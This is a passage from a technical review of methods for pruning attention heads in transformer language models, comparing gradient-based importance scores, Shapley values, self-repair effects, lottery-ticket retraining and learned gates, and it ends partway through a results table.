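ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so removing one head removes it from every layer. This may be why it lost almost 7 points when only a quarter of its heads were removed. The other results look impressive, although these tasks may need few heads.

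The experiments don't show how much of this comes from recomputing. Guo and Sheridan's main baseline ranks heads once by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention weights. Greedy-Gnorm kept accuracy higher on all four models, but the two methods differ in what they measure and how often they measure it, so either difference could explain the gap. The baselines don't include Greedy-Gnorm's own score computed once, which would isolate the effect of recomputing, or the importance score of Michel and colleagues.

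Guo and Sheridan also reversed their ranking, removing the highest-scoring heads first, and accuracy collapsed quickly. This is good evidence that the score carries information about a head's importance. But the reversed version also recomputes the scores after each removal, so it doesn't test the effect of recomputing.

Their most direct evidence is that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers as well as its own. Recomputing would be pointless without this change, but the change matters for pruning only if it alters the order of the heads. If every score doubled, for example, the same head would be removed next.

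### Averaging over many orders of removal

Instead of updating a ranking, one can build the interactions between heads into the score from the beginning. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Start with every gate closed and open the gates one at a time in some order. A head's contribution is the gain in performance when its gate opens, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

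$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\pi \in P} \left[ V(A_\pi \cup \{h\}) - V(A_\pi) \right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of orders, $A_\pi$ contains the heads whose gates open before $h$ in order $\pi$, and $V$ is the model's accuracy minus its accuracy with no heads.

If performance is measured by the reduction in loss, head A gets 0.675 in the orders where it comes before B and 0.018 in those where it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.346, and B's is the same. C gets 0.03. Pruning by this ranking removes C first and then A or B, which is the best choice, without recomputing anything.

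But Shapley values can rank overlapping heads too high. If removing C did 0.2 damage instead of 0.03, C would still be the first head removed, although removing A does only 0.018 damage as long as B stays. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly between A and B, but someone who wants to remove one head needs to know how much damage that removal would do.

Computing exact Shapley values would require testing every subset of heads. Held and Yang therefore remove heads in randomly sampled orders and stop each run when fewer than half of the heads remain. They also stop sampling a head once it is probably not harmful. Their estimates mostly describe what a head does while most of the others remain, so they cover only part of the interactions between heads that the full definition includes.

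Held and Yang tested the method in 15 languages on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model they had fine-tuned on English sentence pairs. For each language, they removed the heads with clearly negative values, between 4 and 9 of the 144. Average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.2%. Removing the same number by Michel and colleagues' importance score gave 74.1%, and removing random heads gave 70.1%. Much of the advantage probably comes from the sign of the values, which the importance score discards. One head in the sixth layer had a negative value for 14 of the languages and a positive one for Swahili.

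When Held and Yang removed many more heads, the Shapley ranking beat the gradient-based one by 12.2 points with 44% of the heads left, but its average advantage over all levels of pruning was 0.6 points. The gradient-based ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then neither model was much better than chance. Shapley values also took about 100 times as much computation, or several days on one graphics card. The rankings also differ in sign and in performance measure, so considering heads jointly can't account for all of the 12.2 points.

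### Idle heads and heads with a backup

If removing a head does no harm, the head may do nothing useful. Other heads may also already provide enough of the same thing, as in the example with A and B. A third possibility is *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network change what they do during the same forward pass and make up for the missing head.

To measure self-repair, researchers start from a head's direct effect, here the part of the correct word's logit that comes straight from the head's output. If nothing downstream responded to the removal, the logit would fall by exactly this amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

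$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In the example with A and B, self-repair is zero because removing A lowers the logit by the full 4. The only reason the loss barely changes is that B's contribution is enough to keep the answer right.

The best-known case comes from the name task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that normally don't do this but take over when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that removing the three name movers changes the direct effects of all the attention heads downstream of them. A test that removes only the name movers would therefore underestimate how much the intact model relies on them. The backup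 heads appear inactive until the name movers are removed.

### How much of the loss comes back

Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. For middle layers, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

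Part of this response came from later attention layers that increased their contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the most likely word's logit and now lowered it less. When layer 23 was removed, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward layers.

These two responses have different implications for redundancy. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is 0.7, but the model has no backup for the head. The removal effect correctly measures the head's net contribution of 0.3. When a backup head takes over, however, the removal effect understates what the removed head contributes to the intact model.

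The importance score also treats the two cases differently. A derivative with respect to the gate includes all downstream changes to first order, so it accounts for a later layer that subtracts in proportion. It can miss a backup head that starts working only after the main head's output has fallen a long way. Suppose a main head provides a margin of $4\xi$, and its backup provides nothing until $\xi$ falls below 0.5 and then gradually rises to 4. Removing the main head leaves the loss unchanged, yet its score is 0.072, while the idle backup's score is 0. Pruning by score therefore removes the backup first, which also leaves the loss unchanged. After that, removing the main head raises the loss by 0.675, but its score is still 0.072.

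McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one narrow kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of their models. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still lowered the logit noticeably. It also varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

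Some of this repair comes from the arithmetic of the final normalisation step, which divides each token's vector by a scaling factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows a little. With $S$ and $S'$ for the scaling factor before and after removal, and no other downstream changes, Rushing and Nanda write the effect on the logit as

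$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in the scaling factor offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Setting a head's gate to zero seems especially likely to trigger this repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scaling factor shrank on 100% of tokens when the head's output was zeroed, 99% when it was replaced with an average, and 91% when it was replaced with output from other text. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though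 the head had directly supported that word. The repair is a benefit for pruning, because the pruned model has it too, but for someone who wants to know what the head does, it is mostly a side effect of the test.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little damage. This is plausible but untested. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in models that predict the next word, while Michel and colleagues' 2019 experiments used a translation model and a BERT classifier. Saturation and overlap would also make single removals look harmless, and removing a head that really is idle would do little damage even without self-repair.

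They also argue that self-repair is a limited problem for researchers looking for the few heads behind a behaviour, because importance is so unequal that the top heads still stand out after partial repair. The scores of borderline heads are less reliable, and pruning depends on them.

A practical check, based on the example with A and B, is to recompute the other heads' scores after removing one. If the removed head was idle, the scores should stay about the same. If some rise sharply, the model now depends more on those heads, and removing them next would be risky.

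### Why would a model have backups?

Backup heads seem wasteful, since nobody removes heads during normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that they arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes spares useful. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it and still compensated for removed components.

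Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative idea, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer adjusts the current guess at the next word to reduce its error. Several heads can do the same task, and the first one to do it also leaves a signal that the task is finished. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead, without having to be a specialised spare.

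An experiment by Rushing and Nanda fits this idea. In GPT-2 medium, they added three times a head's output to the same head's input. The head's direct effect then fell, as it should if the output contains a signal that the task is done. But other heads responded in the opposite way, or in a mixture of both. Rushing and Nanda also note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have this kind of repair. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to some tasks.

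### Importance during training

All these tests use a fully trained model. To see when the differences between heads arise, Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) of training their small German-to-English model, which has 6 layers and 8 heads per layer.

In the first two epochs of training, performance fell roughly linearly as more heads were removed, and low-scoring heads were no safer to remove than others. From epoch 10 onwards, removing up to 40% of the heads still preserved 85% to 90% of the BLEU score. The results suggest that the important heads become established early in training, but not immediately.

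A model with a BLEU of 30 that kept 85% to 90% of its score would lose 3 to 4.5 points, more than most people would accept. The experiment tested whether heads were redundant as a group at different points in training. It gives little evidence about whether the model needed those heads for training, because every model had trained with all its heads until it was pruned, and Michel and colleagues didn't continue training afterward.

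A mathematical model gives one possible explanation of this pattern. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a single attention layer that has to pick out the one token in each sequence that contains a hidden signal. All the other tokens are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of a few features, which are fixed directions shared by all sequences. Each head computes its own attention weights, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

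During training in this model, all the heads first move together towards the average signal. They later separate and pick up the remaining features one after another, starting with those that vary most. Heads that are still nearly identical would have nearly identical importance scores, which fits the first epochs of the translation model. If this explains those scores, "equally important" early in training could mean that the heads are interchangeable rather than all necessary. Closing some of the gates would still do damage, because it would shrink the sum of the heads' outputs.

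Sagitova and colleagues also pruned their trained models, rescaling the output after each removal to make up for the missing heads. They could remove heads without serious loss until about one head per hidden feature was left. The number of heads a model needs may therefore depend on how many distinct things it has to detect, or it may simply be about half of the heads it was trained with. The pruning results they plot can't distinguish these rules on their own, because they are for eight heads and four features, where one head per feature is also half of the heads. The model also has only one layer and no feed-forward part, so no later layers can compensate for the removed heads.

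### Removing heads and continuing to train

Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, come closer to testing whether heads are redundant from the start. They removed heads early in training and then let the smaller model finish. Their procedure follows the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to be good enough for it to train well without the rest. It works as follows:

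1. Train the full model for a short time and save its weights.
2. Train a little further and remove the heads with the lowest scores.
3. Return the remaining heads to their saved weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough heads are gone, then train the model to the end.

Their score is a head's "confidence", the largest attention weight it gives to any one word, averaged over a set of texts. It isn't based on a gradient. They removed eight heads per round from a Turkish-to-English model with 144 heads. With 67% of the heads gone, average BLEU was 0.1 points higher than the full model's. It was 0.1 points lower with 72% gone and 0.7 points lower with 83% gone.

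This is far better than Michel and colleagues' result from pruning after training. Behnke and Heafield attribute the improvement to pruning during training and to their choice of score, but the comparison can't separate the two, since the models and data also differ. The additional training is probably the main reason. It lets the remaining heads adapt to the loss of the others, so a head that is essential in a finished model may be easy to replace earlier on. Held and Yang avoid retraining, citing a finding by Prasanna and colleagues that many different subnetworks perform equally well once trained, so success after retraining is weak evidence about the particular heads that survived.

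Behnke and Heafield then tested whether the model had ever needed the removed heads. For each pruned English-to-German model, they trained a new model from random weights, with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned one. The full model had 48 encoder heads, and the table shows the change in average BLEU relative to it.

| Encoder heads removed | Pruned early in training | Same layout trained from the beginning |
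|---|---|---|
| 56% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 63% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 69% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 81% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 88% | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The pruned model did better every time, so the removed heads seem to have helped during training even though the final model worked well without them. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so most of the heads were close to redundant from the start. Behnke and Heafield write that the difference widens as more heads are removed, but in their results it peaks at 75% and then shrinks.

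Heads can also be redundant in the sense that a model trained without them would do just as well, even if they can't all be removed after training. Behnke and Heafield trained large English-to-German models with different numbers of heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide. Average BLEU was 30.1 with 16 heads, 30.4 with 8, 29.8 with 4 and 29.5 with 2, so half of the usual 16 heads were unnecessary in this test. Yet Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the heads from a trained English-to-French model of the same design before quality fell. The comparison is loose because the languages differ, but the reason seems to be that a model trained with 16 heads can spread its work across all of them and then depends on that arrangement.

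### How spare heads could help training

The lottery explanation is that more heads mean more chances of a good start. If each head had a 10% chance of starting with useful weights, a layer with 2 heads would have a 19% chance of getting at least one, and a layer with 16 heads would have an 81% chance. Once training has developed the heads that started well, the others can be removed.

Behnke and Heafield interpret their results this way, but their procedure allows another explanation. They reset the surviving heads to weights saved after 25,000 updates, not to the original random weights. All 48 encoder heads had trained together during those updates, so the advantage over a fresh start could come from early training in a larger model rather than from luck in the starting weights. Resetting the survivors to their original random weights would help to separate the two explanations.

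Spare heads might also help training escape a poor arrangement. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, chance can leave too many heads aligned with one side of a feature and too few with the other. With eight heads and two features, some of the misplaced heads later switched sides, the split became even and the loss fell. Sagitova and colleagues take this as a sign that having several heads helps training avoid getting stuck.

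Their other results weaken the case for heads beyond the necessary number. They also trained a modified form of attention that can switch off heads that don't match the current signal. When the signal could take only a few distinct values, this version reached the lowest possible error once it had one head per value, and adding more did not help. With standard softmax, spare heads did some harm. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant input still adds noise to the average.

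McGrath and colleagues suggest that backups could be useful because training sometimes damages parts of a network. An update that improves most of the model may break one head, and a model with a backup would lose less performance while that head recovers. They call this a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it, since they studied only a fully trained model.

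## Learning the gates instead of scoring them

The importance score comes from derivatives measured while most gates are open, yet people use it to decide which heads to remove together. The main alternative is to train all the gates together, with a penalty for open gates. Voita, Talbot and colleagues did this with translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), the same year as Michel and colleagues' work.

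### A price for every open gate

The ideal penalty would be a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each open gate. For the two identical heads A and B from the earlier example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss plus the penalty is 0.20 with both gates open, 0.12 with one open and 0.69 with neither open. The best choice is therefore to keep exactly one head, but a ranking computed once can't produce that result.

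But gradient descent can't minimise the number of open gates, because that number jumps by 1 as soon as a gate opens at all and is flat everywhere else. Penalising the sum of the gate values would give usable derivatives, but it wouldn't reliably remove heads. In the example, one gate at 0.92 and two gates at 0.46 give the same loss and the same penalty, so training could leave both gates half open.

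Voita and colleagues solved this with random gates. Louizos, Welling and Kingma had introduced the distribution they used, called Hard Concrete, in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017). Gale, Elsen and Hooker write out the sampling steps in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). With $u$ a random number between 0 and 1, they are

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad \xi = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

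The first step gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range slightly at both ends, because $\gamma$ is below 0 and $\zeta$ is above 1. The third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts only $\log \alpha$, which has one value per head.

For example, with $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$, which stretches to $-0.057$ and is clipped to 0. A draw of $u = 0.3$ gives a gate of 0.16. Over many draws, the gate is exactly 0 about 17% of the time and exactly 1 equally often. If training lowers $\log\alpha$ to $-4$, the gate is exactly 0 about 92% of the time.

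The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so training can use its derivative. Voita and colleagues add these probabilities up, which gives the expected number of open gates, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{h} P(\xi_h \neq 0)$$

Voita and colleagues drew new gate values for every batch, so training covered many combinations of open and closed heads. The randomness also discouraged half-open gates, whose values would keep changing between batches. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always 0 or almost always 1, so they could fix it at that value.

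### Four encoder heads out of 48

Voita and colleagues used models with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer. They started from a trained model, put gates on the 48 encoder self-attention heads, and continued to train the encoder's weights along with the gates. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads.

On English-Russian data from WMT, a yearly translation competition, they removed 38 of the 48 heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, they removed all but 4, which lowered it by 0.25. The subtitles are probably easier to translate because their sentences average 8 tokens, compared with 24 in the WMT data.

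They also put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. For each pruned model, they then trained another model with the same number of heads in each layer, starting from random weights.

| Data | Heads left (of 144) | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (full model: 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
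| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles (full model: 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Models trained from scratch did worse than the pruned models every time, by up to 0.5 points. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles if there are only a few of them from the start. But the pruned models started from a trained model, so they may simply have had more training in total.

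Pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first and generally removed encoder-decoder heads last. Most of the encoder-decoder heads that remained were in the decoder's upper layers. This fits the tests by Michel and colleagues that pruned one layer at a time, where pruning the last encoder-decoder layer hurt performance most.

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had sorted the encoder heads by what they attend to. A *positional* head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. A *syntactic* head identifies a grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on distance would. In the subtitle model, the best head for linking an object to its verb did so correctly 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the guess. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 encoder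 heads left, the model still had heads for all of these functions, and pruning removed the specialised heads last.

They also ranked the heads by importance, but with *layer-wise relevance propagation* instead of a gradient. This method starts from the logit of the model's top choice and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the division layer by layer. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a sum, they get 75% and 25% of its relevance. The highest-ranked heads mostly had one of the functions above, so the ranking roughly agrees with the pruning. Voita and colleagues don't measure this agreement or test the gradient-based score.

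A surviving head also differs slightly from the original because its weights have changed. When few heads were left, Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads, and positional heads started to track grammatical relations as well.

A head's survival doesn't show that removing it alone would hurt the model, either. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) used the same gates on a model that summarises news articles. They removed 34 of 64 heads, and the score for word overlap with human summaries only fell from 38.76 to 38.67. All the positional heads survived and made up almost half of the remaining heads. Yet when Baan and colleagues removed single heads from the intact model, the only one that made a significant difference was a head specifically trained to copy words.

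### Choosing exactly K heads

With a penalty, the number of heads left can't be predicted. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that number hard to control. When they raised the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014, the number left in BERT fell from 30 to 11. Sometimes a higher $\lambda$ left more heads, and no value, however small, left more than 117 of the 144.

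Their own method lets the user choose the number of heads, $K$. Each head has a trainable number $w_h$. In each training step, the program adds random noise to these numbers and selects the $K$ heads with the largest results. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this is the same as drawing $K$ heads one at a time without replacement, with each remaining head's chance proportional to $e^{w_h}$.

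Selecting the largest numbers has no useful derivative, so the method replaces it with $K$ rounds of softmax. Write $r_h^{(1)}$ for head $h$'s number with the noise added:

$$g_h^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_h\!\left(r^{(k)}/\tau\right), \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\left(1 - g_h^{(k)}\right), \qquad \xi_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_h^{(k)}$$

If a head gets nearly all the weight in one round, the logarithm makes its number very low in the next, so another head gets the most weight. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the choice sharper. For three heads with numbers 2, 1 and 0 and $K = 2$, the gates are about 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26 at $\tau = 1$, and almost exactly 1, 1 and 0 at $\tau = 0.1$. They add up to 2 in both cases.

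Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained BERT and its gates together, starting at a temperature of $\tau = 1000$, where every gate has nearly the same value, and gradually lowering $\tau$ towards zero. With $K = 12$, the selected heads stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, but without the gradual decrease in $\tau$ they never settled.

A simpler version, called a straight-through estimator, uses the exact selection in the forward pass and computes derivatives as if the selection step had left the numbers unchanged. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used it to pick exactly 32 heads in each of three language models. They were looking for heads that affect whether a model reports a change researchers made to its internal activations. They swapped these heads' outputs between runs with and without the change, rather than zeroing them. The learned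 sets had larger effects than random sets of the same size from the same layers.

### Two ways to choose from the same trained model

A fair comparison with the gradient-based score has to use the same trained weights. Li, Cotterell and Sachan froze a trained model, learned the gates in one further pass through the training data, and gave the gradient-based score about the same amount of computation. BERT's scores are percent accuracy on MultiNLI, and the translation model's are BLEU.

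| Model | Heads left | Gradient-based score | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (144 heads) | 108 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| | 84 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| | 60 | 81.7 | 79.7 |
| | 48 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| | 36 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| | 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 |
| | 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 |
| German-English translation (72 heads) | 64 | 29.1 | 34.3 |
| | 60 | 11.2 | 32.2 |
| | 48 | 2.6 | 31.6 |
| | 36 | 1.2 | 25.8 |
| | 24 | 0.1 | 20.4 |
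| | 12 | 0.05 | 3.8 |

With 24 heads left, the learned gates are ahead by 23 percentage points on BERT and by 20 BLEU points on translation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that learned scores are more useful for pruning than gradient-based ones.

For BERT, learned gates beat the gradient-based score only under heavy pruning. As long as at least 48 heads remain, the score does about as well or up to 2 points better. To lose at most a point of accuracy, pruning would have to stop at around 84 heads with either method. By the time the learned gates are far ahead, BERT has lost about 14 points even with them. In translation, however, the learned gates are better from the first cuts, while the model is still useful.

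The learned gates likely do better because they are trained on the loss of the pruned model as a whole, while each gradient-based score estimates the effect of one head at a time. Outdated scores can't fully explain the gap, because the gradient-based method recomputed its scores during pruning. The missing normalisation by layer may also account for part of the gap in translation. Results from the learned gates are noisy, with 20.4 BLEU at 24 heads but only 16.6 at 28, so differences of a few points mean little.

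### How few heads could a model manage with?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan also trained the gates and the model's weights together. BERT then reached 79.7% with 12 heads, and the translation model reached 30.3 BLEU with 4 heads, compared with 56.3% and 0.2 BLEU when the weights were frozen. With the gates of Voita and colleagues, trained the same way, the results were 76.9% and 29.1 BLEU.

These results show how few heads a model could work with if the rest of it adapts, not whether a ranking finds the heads that a trained model relies on. In the most extreme case, the translation model reached 20.6 BLEU with one head out of 72. That head must have been an encoder-decoder head, since the decoder would otherwise receive nothing from the source sentence. No single head contributed that much in the original model, where keeping one head gave 0.05 BLEU.

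The three methods that trained gates and weights together were also within 0.3 BLEU of each other when only one head was left. They may all have found the same head, or the choice between suitable heads may hardly matter after retraining.

One could test this by removing heads according to the gradient-based score and then training the smaller model further. Li, Cotterell and Sachan don't report this experiment. If BERT came close to 79.7% with the 12 heads that the score ranks highest, the retraining would explain most of the improvement. Their claim that Michel and colleagues greatly underestimated how many heads are removable therefore compares results with and without retraining, at least for BERT. The same is true of comparing the 38 encoder heads that Voita and colleagues removed with the 20% of heads that Michel and colleagues could remove without retraining.

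### Heads that help, hinder or do nothing

Recent work on large language models mostly leaves the weights frozen. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learned gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, to sort heads by their role in a task without making the models smaller.

A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The model may need the head, or the head may make no difference, so training didn't move the gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates three times. The first fit has no penalty. The other two start from its result, and one pushes all the gates gently towards 1 while the other pushes them towards 0.

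| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 ($G^+$) | Gate when pushed towards 0 ($G^-$) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the head helps | high | high |
| Interfering: the head hinders | low | low |
| Irrelevant: the head does nothing | high | low |

The irrelevance score is $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$. A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ gets 0.90. (One passage of the paper swaps the two symbols, which would give this head 0.0025.) Unlike Michel and colleagues' importance score, this method separates helpful heads from harmful ones.

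For syntax and common-sense questions, 63% to 65% of the heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating, but for mathematics 53% were facilitating. When Nam and colleagues closed gates one after another, the probability of the right answer fell for facilitating heads, stayed about the same for irrelevant ones and rose for interfering ones. The other gates stayed at their $G^+$ values during this check, so it doesn't show what the same removals would do to the intact model. "Interfering" applies only to the task tested, since a head that hinders grammar questions may be useful for something else.

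Gates can also be trained to preserve one ability while removing another, which no ranking addresses. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to preserve a model's ability to follow a written instruction but remove its ability to work out the same task from examples, and another set to do the reverse. They trained each set on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals and the gates preserved learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to 0%. The gates meant to preserve instruction following worked less well, and accuracy with an instruction dropped to 21%.

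Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, adapted the method to find heads that contribute to confident wrong answers. They closed 6 to 8 heads and report that the models' confidence then matched their accuracy better, while accuracy changed little. They usually fit the gates on fewer than 50 examples, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so chance may have strongly influenced which heads they chose. Their formula also gives the label "interfering" to heads that Nam and colleagues call "irrelevant", but this doesn't change which heads they close, because they treat the two groups alike.

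### Removing heads to suppress memorised text

In October 2026, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used learned gates to test whether removing heads makes language models repeat less of their training text. They count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. (They also tested lengths of 16 and 50.)

They froze the weights of GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads, and trained gates that are always exactly open or closed. With $\alpha_h$ for the trainable number behind head $h$'s gate, they minimised

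$$\max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} - \log r\right) + \lambda \sum_h \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha_h)$$

The first term is zero as long as the pruned model's perplexity is at most $r$ times the original's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. With $r = 1$, gates can close without a penalty from this term until the pruned model is worse than the original.

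| GPT-2-XL | Heads left | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Learned gates | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random removal (average of five runs) | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

Removing 729 heads cut the number of memorised passages by 91.5% and slightly improved perplexity. In two Pythia models, removing a smaller share of heads cut that number by 83% to 86%.

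Removing heads at random suppressed memorised text even more, so the drop doesn't depend on finding particular "memory heads". With the learned gates, however, the model still works well, at least on Wikipedia articles. Exact repetition is also easy to disrupt. If errors at different tokens were independent, a 7.4% chance of a wrong token at each step would be enough to prevent the model from repeating 91.5% of the passages exactly.

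The perplexity result is less impressive than it looks, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained and tested the gates on different parts of the same Wikipedia data set. GPT-2-XL's memorised passages come from general web pages. If the gates specialised the model for encyclopedia articles, it may have become worse at all web text and so repeated less of it. One measurement suggests that this doesn't fully explain the reduced repetition. The gap between the model's two highest logits halved on memorised passages, from 7.68 to 3.86, but only fell from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages from the same source. Measuring perplexity on those other passages would be a more direct test.

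The random baseline also has a problem. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the experiment with a different benchmark, which led them to remove only 558 heads. Yet they report identical memorisation counts for randomly removing 558 heads and 729 heads, at all three passage lengths. One set of counts is probably a copying error.

### Costs and competing solutions

Learning gates for a frozen model doesn't take much more computation than scoring its heads. Each head has only one number to train, and Nam and colleagues fit their gates in minutes. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used 1,000 steps with 8 passages each, which takes about as much computation as scoring heads by gradient on 8,000 passages. If a model needs fine-tuning anyway, training the gates at the same time adds almost no computation.

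Learning the gates takes more work because each $K$ or $\lambda$ needs a new run, while one gradient-based ranking covers every possible number of heads. The user also has to choose a learning rate and often a cooling schedule, and poor choices can make the gates look worse than they are.

Different runs can also end with different heads. In the example with A and B, the penalty leaves one of the two gates open at random. Under Nam and colleagues' method, one head would then count as facilitating and its twin as irrelevant, and another run could reverse the labels. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In ten runs with different random seeds, 84% of the heads counted as facilitating or interfering at least once, but for the syntax questions, at most 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38%. Nam and colleagues therefore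 recommend fitting the gates several times.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found even less agreement when they learned gates for the connections between components of GPT-2. Each of their 20 runs on the name task kept about 1,000 connections and got nearly 100% of the answers right. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one run, only 20 appeared in all of them. That is still far more than chance would produce, so the runs share a small core. The selection of whole heads may be more stable, since GPT-2 has only 144 heads but more than 30,000 connections.

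How much the solutions differ also depends on what the gates have to preserve. Chen and colleagues compared two goals using another method for learning gates on connections. The two least similar solutions shared 6% of their combined connections when the pruned model only had to prefer the right name, and 34% when it had to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word.

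## Tests of the ranking against chance, repeated runs and rival scores

Learned gates often keep different heads in different runs, and the gradient-based importance score has a similar problem. Pruning by a useful ranking should at least work better than removing heads at random. The ranking should also stay much the same across training runs and scoring datasets, and bear some relation to what the heads visibly do. Pruning by the gradient-based score beats random removal fairly clearly, provided the pruned model is not retrained. The evidence that the score meets the other criteria is weaker and more mixed.

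### Random removal without retraining

Choi and colleagues compared the score with random removal on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes MultiNLI, SST-2, CoLA and MRPC. They pruned fine-tuned BERT models without changing the remaining weights. The table shows the average result over the eight tasks, which is 86.8 for the intact models. The last column gives results for the researchers' own score, which also takes into account how widely a head spreads its attention.

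| Heads removed | Random | Importance score | Score combined with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

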